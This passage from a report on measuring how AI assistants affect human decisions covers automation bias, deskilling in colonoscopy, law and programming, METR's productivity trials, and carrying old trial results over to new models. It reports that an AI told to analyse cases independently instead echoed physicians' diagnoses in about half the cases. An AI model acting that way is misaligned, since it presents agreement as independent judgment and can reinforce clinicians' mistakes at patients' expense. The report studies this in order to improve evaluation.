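Physicians who used the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1% to 16%) than those who wrote down their own answers first, although the difference in total scores was only 3 points and not significant. Writing an answer down may commit people to it, so the second group may have held on to their own worse answers. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people but used a test that treated every case as independent.

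Holding on to one's own answer lowers accuracy when the advice is usually right, as it was here, since the AI alone scored close to 90%, but it should prevent some errors when the advice is wrong. A trial that asks for a judgment first may therefore understate both the assistant's benefit and the automation bias that would occur in a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the start.

The recorded judgment can also affect the AI. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's "independent" analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. The AI was apparently echoing the physician,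 which makes it less likely to correct a mistake and more likely to make the physician feel sure of it. An evaluator can prevent this by storing the first judgment where the assistant cannot read it, unless the assistant's job is to comment on the user's draft, as it was in Nigeria.

### Measuring errors of omission

Having people record a judgment before they see the assistant's output is a poor way to detect errors of omission. These errors happen when people search less carefully because they expect the assistant to flag any problem. People who have to answer first must do the search anyway, so the requirement prevents much of the bias that the evaluator is trying to measure. That may be a good reason for a clinic to adopt it, but a trial measuring these errors needs a different design.

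The evaluator can randomize whether people see the assistant's output from the start, and run it in the background with its output hidden for everyone else. Experts then look for problems in the cases where the assistant flagged nothing. Suppose they find 40 fractures among the unflagged X-rays in each group. If radiologists working alone missed 10 and those with the assistant missed 16, the absence of a flag accounts for about six extra misses.

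The experts have to check cases that nobody had reason to question, and most of those will turn out to be normal. This is expensive, but checking only a random sample reduces the cost.

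## Measuring deskilling and other effects that build up with use

Regular use of an assistant can teach people something, or it can cause *deskilling*, a loss of unaided ability. Taking the assistant away from regular users, as happened in the customer-support outages, therefore shows how they work without it now, not how they would work if they had never had it. An evaluator who confuses these two baselines can badly misjudge the assistant's benefit.

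### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of having an assistant today from the effect of having used it before. The invented assistant in the previous section raised accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. Suppose those figures are for first-time users, and that regular users check its advice less, so they get 80% of cases right with it and only 70% without it.

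| | Without the assistant today | With the assistant today |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it before | 75% | 82.5% |
| Have used it regularly | 70% | 80% |

Let Y(*past*, *today*) be the share of correct decisions, where each argument is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it. For example, Y(1, 0) is the accuracy of regular users who have just lost the assistant. A positive effect here means more correct decisions.

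| Effect | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Regular users compared with people who never had the assistant | +5 |
| Immediate, δ | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | What the assistant does for a first-time user | +7.5 |
| Habituation, Δ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | How regular use changes people's performance with the assistant | −2.5 |
| Skilling, λ | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | How regular use changes people's performance without it | −5 |

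The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because Y(0, 1) cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = τ

In the example, 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. This calculation excludes the skilling effect, so an assistant can improve people's decisions while they have it and still leave them worse off when they lose it.

The skilling effect compares people on the same date, so it can be negative even when nobody's ability declines. Suppose a trainee can solve 40% of problems alone at the start of the year. After a year with an assistant she can solve 55% alone, but after a year without one she would have solved 65%. Her skilling effect is −10 points, although her score rose by 15.

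Each effect can also vary by date, so measuring it at several dates helps to explain why a benefit changes. Suppose people who get an assistant in January gain 7.5 points from it then but only 5 in June. If people who first get it in June gain 7.5 points, habituation accounts for the decline. If they also gain only 5, something else has changed, such as the mix of patients.

### Reading the signs

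Wang and Baiocchi list the possible combinations of signs:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and helps more with use |
| + | − | + | Helps at once, and helps less with use |
| + | − | − | Helps at once, but does harm after enough use |
| − | − | − | Does harm at once, and more harm with use |
| − | + | + | Does harm at first, but helps after enough use |
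| − | + | − | Does harm at first, and less harm with use |

No other combination can occur, because two positive numbers cannot add up to a negative one, nor two negative numbers to a positive one.

A trial that measures only the global effect could give the same +5 result for an assistant whose benefit is fading and for one that people are still learning to use. When the benefit is fading, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training or showing advice only in the cases where it helps most. They suggest realistic practice before people use the assistant on real cases if it does harm at first.

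A fading benefit can mean that people have come to trust the advice too much or that they have stopped listening to it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. An evaluator could also measure accuracy separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, as in a test for automation bias, because trusting the assistant too much lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong, while ignoring it lowers accuracy when the advice is right.

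### Why switching the assistant on and off can mislead

Suppose a hospital runs a trial among regular users of the invented assistant, switching it on for some cases and off for others at random. The trial compares 80% with 70% and reports a gain of 10 points. Compared with never having had the assistant, the gain is only 5. The assistant has damaged the trial's control condition, and the trial counts that damage as a benefit:

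Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = τ − λ = 5 − (−5) = 10

An assistant that teaches its users something produces the opposite error. If regular users scored 78% without it, the same trial would show a gain of only 2 points.

A trial that switches the assistant on and off from case to case can also mislead when past use doesn't change people's unaided skill. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for people who are new to an assistant and, because they have it for only some of their cases, get less used to it than they would in ordinary practice. If full use eventually made people 20 percentage points more likely to follow advice on a yes-or-no decision, and the advice were right 85% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 20 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 14 points. People who had the assistant for half their cases would get only half of that increase, so the trial would understate the gain by 7 points. If people instead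 started ignoring the assistant after seeing it make mistakes, the trial would overstate the gain.

### The double-wedge design

Randomizing people to have the assistant throughout or not at all gives a sound estimate of the global effect, but not of the other three effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to estimate all four. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start using the assistant at staggered times. Their design adds staggered withdrawals, a group that has the assistant throughout, and a group that never has it.

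On any given date, the evaluator estimates the immediate effect by comparing people who have just started using the assistant with people who have not had it yet. The evaluator estimates the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the assistant with people who have not had it yet, and habituation by comparing people who have had it from the beginning with people who have just started.

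The design needs many participants. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing them among the groups. In a trial with 200 clinicians and five periods, about 25 would have the assistant throughout, 30 would never have it, 85 would start using it later, and 60 would lose it partway through. By the last period, only the 55 clinicians who never switched contribute to the estimate of the global effect, so its confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as in a simple trial with 100 clinicians in each group. The estimate of the skilling effect in that period relies on about 18 clinicians who have just lost the assistant and 30 who never had it.

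In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, people gradually followed the advice more often. The double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching only in trials with more than about 175 people when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when its influence was weak. The median trial in their literature review had 89 people.

A small trial can use a cheaper design. The evaluator gives the assistant to a random half of the participants, then tests everyone without it at the end. This measures the global effect during the trial and the skilling effect on a single date. Finding out whether lost skill comes back would require following people after they lose the assistant.

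Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the assistant stays the same during the trial and that colleagues don't influence one another. Language models that adapt to their users break the first assumption. If colleagues share advice, the evaluator may have to assign whole sites to each schedule.

Few trials have looked for these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials, all of which included people who used an assistant more than once. Of these, 51 (18.6%) examined whether the assistant's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to it. The count of 51 is approximate, because an AI tool made the initial classifications and the one researcher who checked them changed 36 on this question.

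### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off at random by date. The study covers 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

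| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is a direct estimate of the skilling effect if nothing else changed. As in the invented example, comparing only the days with AI on and off would show a gain of about 3 points, even though detection with the AI was about 3 points *lower* than unaided detection had been before the AI was introduced. That drop was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI for this reason. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials had found an average gain of 8.1 points.

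#### Criticisms of the study

The random dates make the days with AI on and off comparable, but the deskilling estimate compares the months before AI was introduced with the months after, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that heavier workloads could have reduced detection.

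The patients may also have differed. Adjusting for their age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Polish centers without AI went through the same suspension, so a difference-in-differences comparison with them could have removed much of the doubt.

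Two secondary measures give fairly weak evidence against a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that neither measure fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. But the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by 20%, about the same proportion as the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas found stayed the same, but these were so rare that the confidence interval includes a drop of almost half.

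Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen might search less carefully on a day without the marks. The skilling effect includes both lost skill and changed habits, and a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way. But a hospital could probably correct a habit faster than restore a lost skill.

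Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among those who wrote to the journal about the study. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

#### Later studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of an AI system. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, the measure that Norway's national registry records.

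| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but it does not rule out a drop of up to about five percentage points.

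The difference in timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

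The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their colonoscopies in the final phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. Like the invented trainee, they might have improved more without the AI, but the study had no comparison group that never used it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

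The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-center study in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after the center began using AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors can improve over three years for reasons other than AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

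*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. That evidence is a reason to monitor detection on days when the AI is off, but it is too weak to show that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss of skill.

#### Signs of learning at Penda

In Penda's study with OpenAI, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had AI Consult. The first alert depends on what the clinician wrote before getting any advice about that patient, so the decline suggests clinicians had started avoiding mistakes the software used to flag.

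They may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the software without changing the care they gave, and Penda was coaching them at the same time. Because they knew a check was coming, their first drafts don't show how they would have worked without one. Measuring the skilling effect would have required taking the tool away from some of them. The customer-support agents who stayed fast during outages are better evidence of learning because they were working without their tool, but they are evidence only for speed.

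### Legal reasoning

Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota expected AI to weaken law students' understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), they report a randomized trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 second- and third-year students, who had three hours to complete four tasks.

| Task | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
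| Summarize a legal rule from five sources (75 minutes) | AI group only | AI group did better and finished sooner |
| Answer six questions without the sources (10 minutes) | Nobody | AI group did no worse |
| Apply the rule to a client's situation (60 minutes) | Nobody | AI group did better |
| Revise the client memo (20 minutes) | Everybody | Weak drafts improved, some strong ones got worse |

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved the summaries by 50% to 70%. More surprisingly, students who had used AI earlier did better without it in the third task.

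The AI group still had some help from AI in the third task, however. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, explains that students could consult their own summaries. The AI group therefore had better notes, which AI had helped to write. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, co-author Daniel Schwarcz says that the group's advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the summaries, and concludes that AI had helped students understand the law. But the same pattern would appear if they understood it no better and copied from better notes. The six questions are a cleaner test because students answered them without the sources, and the AI group did no worse on them.

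#### Criticism and reply

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* objected that 75 minutes was too short for students in the control group to absorb the material properly and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the researchers had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group used 69.46 minutes on average. He acknowledged that they could not tell how much of that time the students had spent reading.

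The average does not prove Schwarcz right, because when people use all but five or six minutes of a 75-minute limit on average, many of them have probably reached it. He accepted that some students would have done better with more time, but argued that lawyers often work under time pressure too. The trial therefore supports using AI to get through unfamiliar material quickly, but it is weaker evidence about lawyers who have time to read.

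Another commenter noted that both memos required working within an existing legal framework. Advising a client through an emotional dispute with no obvious framework might produce different results.

#### Why some strong drafts got worse

Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their writing less precise, though he calls this speculation. Chance could also have contributed. A memo with a very high grade has often had some luck with the grader, so its next version will tend to get a lower grade even if it is just as good. Very low grades tend to rise for the same reason. Since everyone used AI for the revision, the trial cannot show how much the grades would have changed without it. A future trial could have half the students revise their memos without AI.

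Schwarcz also stresses that a three-hour experiment cannot show how years of AI use affect a lawyer's skills, and he considers that long-term effect the greater risk.

### Programming and other skills

Shen and Tamkin's randomized experiment for Anthropic, published in 2026, tested how AI affects people learning to program. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that, among 52 novice software engineers, those with access to AI showed weaker understanding, code reading and debugging than those without it, and did not work significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against its commercial interest. The experiment tested how well novices acquired new skills, so it does not show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

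The effect was greatest among participants who used AI passively. That part of the finding is less certain because participants chose how to use it, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to let the AI do the work.

Experiments outside programming have also found losses after short periods of use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On three further problems, those who had used it did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. This randomized comparison estimates the skilling effect, but only at the moment of withdrawal, when people may be annoyed or thrown off. A test a week later would show whether they had learned less.

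In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. Those who asked the AI for help did worse afterwards than those who did not, but they may have asked because they were finding the puzzles harder. The researchers also varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was low. Comparing later scores between the low-cost and high-cost groups would avoid this selection problem, as randomized encouragement does.

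Wu and colleagues also found that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. An employer who sees only assisted work may therefore not notice a loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about Codeforces, a competitive programming website where someone who practices with AI and someone who lets AI do the practice can submit equally good solutions. Yao linked 10,419 users to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI, and found patterns suggesting that the qualifying rounds admit those who practice and screen out those who don't. Nobody assigned these users to a way of using AI, so the data cannot show how much skill anyone lost because of it, but they do suggest that a supervised test without AI can reveal differences that ordinary work hides.

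The law students' results look better than those on fractions, perhaps because of how people used the AI. The law students were told to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, while people solving fractions could type "answer?" and move on. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a related idea by giving some AI users feedback intended to make them think about how much work they were handing over. On a later test without AI, these users scored close to people who had never had it. Good design may therefore prevent much of the loss of skill, but in this experiment it did not make people better than they would have been without AI.

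### Whether lost skill matters if the assistant is always there

If the assistant in the invented example is always available, nobody works at the 70% level, and people are five points better off for having it. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, draws a parallel with surgery in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He used to worry that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can deal with many of those complications.

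Van de Sande and colleagues call this kind of change *skill reallocation*. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can pay more attention to parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider reallocation harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

Occasional outages are a fairly weak reason to worry about average accuracy. If the assistant is available for a share *u* of cases, regular users' advantage over people who never had it is:

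*u*τ + (1 − *u*)λ = 5*u* − 5(1 − *u*)

At 99% availability the advantage is 4.9 points, and it disappears only if the assistant is unavailable half the time. Even when the average advantage is positive, an outage can be disastrous if it comes when many patients need urgent decisions.

A more serious worry is that losing skill makes people less able to notice when the assistant is wrong. The global effect already includes the mistakes they miss, but only at the assistant's usual error rate. Suppose regular users are right in 92% of cases when the advice is right and 12% when it is wrong. If the advice is wrong in 15% of cases, their overall accuracy is 80%, as before. If a faulty update raises the share of wrong advice to 40% and nobody notices, their accuracy falls to 60%. First-time users, who are right in 90% of cases when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong, would fall only to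 70%. Measuring the global effect before the update would not have revealed this difference.

The claim that the assistant makes up for lost skill also has to be true. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, presents one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and reads the Polish study as showing that AI still finds more. With AI, the doctors found more than they did on days without it, but no more than they had before it was introduced. If those figures reflect the AI's true effect, patients lost out even when doctors used it.

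Chehade's parallel also depends on the technology having improved while surgeons who already knew how to open an abdomen were still available. A hospital that introduces AI today has doctors who trained without it and can step in, but it may not have them in 20 years if trainees never learn to work without it.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Regular users of the invented assistant make ten more errors per 100 cases without it, so practice on real patients would lead to more errors. If they worked without it in one case out of 20, their overall accuracy would fall by half a percentage point, unless the practice restored some of their skill. Simulated cases would avoid these extra errors on real patients. They would also make a decline easier to detect, because experts can establish the right answers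 beforehand.

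## When nobody works without the assistant, or the assistant has changed

Most of the comparisons described so far require some people to work without the assistant, and the assistant to stay much the same until somebody can use the results. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has had trouble meeting both requirements while measuring how AI affects people's work.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

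METR ran its first trial of programmers between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers defined each task before the toss, so AI could not appear to raise productivity just by leading them to split their work into more pieces.

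Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports separate estimates for programmers from the first trial and for new recruits.

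| | First trial | Second experiment, returning programmers | Second experiment, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have slowed the original programmers down at first and sped them up later. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable for measuring AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

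More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The lower pay probably made this selection worse.

The missing people and tasks are those for which programmers expected AI to save the most time. If those expectations are even roughly right, the true time savings are larger than 18% and 4%, and METR thinks this is likely. The first trial gives some reason to doubt the expectations, because programmers in it were wrong about whether AI helped them. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall and by 12% where programmers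 had predicted a substantial saving. Programmers may therefore be able to tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate how much it helps.

The comparison of the remaining tasks stays fair if programmers hold back a task before the coin toss that decides whether they can use AI on it, but not if they drop the task after the toss. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they dropped the tasks that were taking longest, work without AI would look faster than it was. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

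### What the same selection would do to a study of errors

METR measured time, so neither experiment shows whether AI led to worse decisions. In the first trial, the projects had very high standards and other developers usually reviewed the code before it became part of the project, so mistakes introduced by AI would often have appeared in the results as extra time spent on corrections. To learn about errors that nobody corrected, researchers have to examine the code itself, as in the studies of code quality after projects adopted Cursor.

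Selection would distort a study of errors too, but the direction of the distortion is harder to predict. Suppose programmers submit 70 of every 100 tasks to a trial and hold back the other 30. The table shows two possible reasons for holding tasks back, with invented error rates.

| Tasks | Errors unaided | Errors with the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted to the trial | 5% | 5% | 0 |
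| 30 held back because they are too hard to do alone | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| 30 held back because they are tedious, and people leave them to the assistant | 5% | 15% | +10 points |

The trial would find no effect under either explanation, but across all 100 tasks the assistant prevents three errors if the first is right and causes three if the second is.

An evaluator could ask participants to list the tasks they hold back, then have experts check a sample of the finished work. This would show the error rate on those tasks with the assistant, but not without it. The evaluator should also report how many tasks people abandoned in each group. Abandoned tasks leave no finished work to check, so if people drop hard tasks when working unaided, their work can look more accurate than it is.

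### Replacing the unaided group

Giving everybody the same task prevents participants from choosing which tasks to submit. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers completed the same task with or without AI features. Fixed cases are especially useful for measuring decisions because experts can agree on the right answers beforehand.

The main weakness of fixed tasks is that they may not resemble real work. Becker and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which AI sped up programmers by 56%. The task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably similar to code the AI had seen in training. Fixed tasks also tend to require little background knowledge. A programmer who knows a project well may catch bad advice that someone new to the code would accept.

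#### Paying people to stop using it

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade people to work without AI. These could be expensive, and METR warns that the cost of trials may rise as the extra effort of working without AI grows. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this figure as weak evidence and suggests that a future survey take away some participants' access for a month.

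People who have lost skills by relying on AI make a poor control group, even if they agree to a short break from it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, about ten minutes of AI use lowered people's unaided performance.

#### Randomizing people instead of tasks

If each person works either always with AI or always without it, nobody can hold back individual tasks to avoid doing them unaided. But a programmer who might accept a few unaided tasks may refuse to join a study that could mean weeks without AI. METR expects this design to worsen the bias in who takes part, and it also gives less precise results for the same number of tasks.

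People assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) compared online workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions to paid research studies. AI assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Researchers almost always paid for the assisted work, even when they had prohibited AI.

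The low rate is reassuring for online experiments, but the workers had volunteered their chat histories, and those who used AI most may have been less willing to share them. An employee facing weeks of difficult work would also have more reason to break the rule than someone filling in an online questionnaire. METR could check compliance in its first trial because it had asked the programmers to record their screens.

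#### Archived cases

Hospitals, courts and companies have records of decisions that people made before AI assistants existed. An evaluator could give a sample of those cases to people who now use an assistant and compare their decisions with the original ones. For example, radiologists could read X-rays from 2019 with an AI program, and experts could use the patients' later records to establish which fractures were there.

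The main weakness is that more than the assistant has changed since 2019. Today's radiologists have different training and guidelines, and they would know they were taking part in a test. The original radiologists may have had a long queue of patients and frequent phone calls. If the new readings are better, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the assistant. A language model's training data may also include a well-known court case and its outcome.

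#### Delayed access for new staff

An employer could randomly give some new employees the assistant immediately and others after six months. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use at work, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The employer can also measure real decisions.

But the results apply mainly to beginners. A trial limited to new staff could miss harm to experts, such as the drop in service among the most skilled customer-support agents. New employees may also have used AI throughout their education. If so, even those who get the assistant later don't show how people work when they have never had one.

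#### Silent deployment

Before introducing an assistant, an organization can run it silently, with its output hidden from the people making decisions, and see how often they make the same mistakes as the assistant without its influence. The organization still has those records after everyone starts using the assistant.

A silent deployment cannot measure unaided decisions once everybody uses an assistant. If doctors use a chatbot on their phones while the hospital silently tests its official assistant, the hospital is recording assisted decisions. At that point, silent deployment is more useful for finding out where a new version would give different advice.

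#### Comparisons in which everyone has AI

METR's newest design lets every participant use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

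The pilot covered one task and measured speed, but researchers could use the same design to count errors. Its main weakness is that it cannot show whether either model is better than no assistant. An older trial may fill that gap. Suppose an old trial found that an assistant reduced errors from 12% to 10%, and a new one finds an error rate of 11% with the latest version and 10% with the original. The net effect of the latest version compared with unaided work is then:

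(10 − 12) + (11 − 10) = −1 percentage point

This calculation requires the two trials to cover similar people and cases. It also assumes that people would still make as many errors without the assistant as they did in the old trial.

Another design randomizes what the AI recommends. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent. The specialists did not know that, for each of four choices about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. They chose the option it favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

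This is strong evidence that the agent influenced the specialists, but it does not show that their decisions got worse, because both options were defensible.

#### Estimates without a control group

Surveys are cheaper than any of these designs, but respondents have to estimate the counterfactual themselves. In METR's survey, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees knew that programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and they reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. People are probably even worse at estimating how many errors an assistant caused, because they don't know about the errors they missed.

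Records of people's work with AI have a similar limitation. METR's *Notes* lists an analysis that used 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with the programming agent Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. A transcript shows what the person and the agent did, but the evaluator still has to guess what the person would have done alone.

METR faced the problem on a larger scale when it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

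*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used Anthropic's earlier pace as the baseline. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

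For an organization that wants to know whether its assistant causes errors, the best of these substitutes is probably delaying access for new staff, combined with giving experienced staff a set of fixed cases. An organization that has already decided to keep some form of AI and only needs to choose between versions can compare them directly, without an unaided group.

### When the model changes before the results appear

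The assistant can also change while researchers are studying it. Luca Righetti's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks with either AI or only the internet. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Publication adds further delay. The results of the independent trial of AI Consult appeared about 11 months after patient enrollment ended.

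Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of language models and grouped the problems they described into nine types. They classified only one type as specific to language models, which is that the assistant may change during the study. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping a fixed version, but few people may still use that version by the time the results are published.

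#### Carrying old results over to a new model

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines what an old trial can show about a model that was not in it. The evaluator gives the new model the recorded information from each trial case and compares its advice with the advice people received. Where the advice is the same, the trial already shows what happens when people receive it. Where it differs, nobody may have received the new advice, so the outcome could be anything from the best possible to the worst.

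Suppose a trial of an old model covered 1,000 cases, and 100 of the decisions contained a serious error. A new model gives the same advice in 92% of the cases.

| | Cases | Errors with the old model | Possible errors with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice | 920 | 70 | 70 |
| Different advice | 80 | 30 | 0 to 80 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 70 to 150 (7% to 15%) |

If people trust both models equally, the new model could lower the error rate by up to three percentage points or raise it by up to five. More generally, if *d* is the share of cases with different advice and *e* is the old error rate in those cases, the change lies between:

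−*de* and *d*(1 − *e*)

The two limits are always *d* apart. With 92% agreement, *d* is 0.08, so the error rate can change by at most eight percentage points in either direction, whatever *e* is. These limits do not include sampling error, which would widen them.

A range of eight points may be narrow enough when errors are common, but not when they are rare. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. The two versions would need to give the same advice in about 99.5% of cases for an evaluator to be sure, from old data alone, that an update would cause no more than five extra failures per 1,000 patients.

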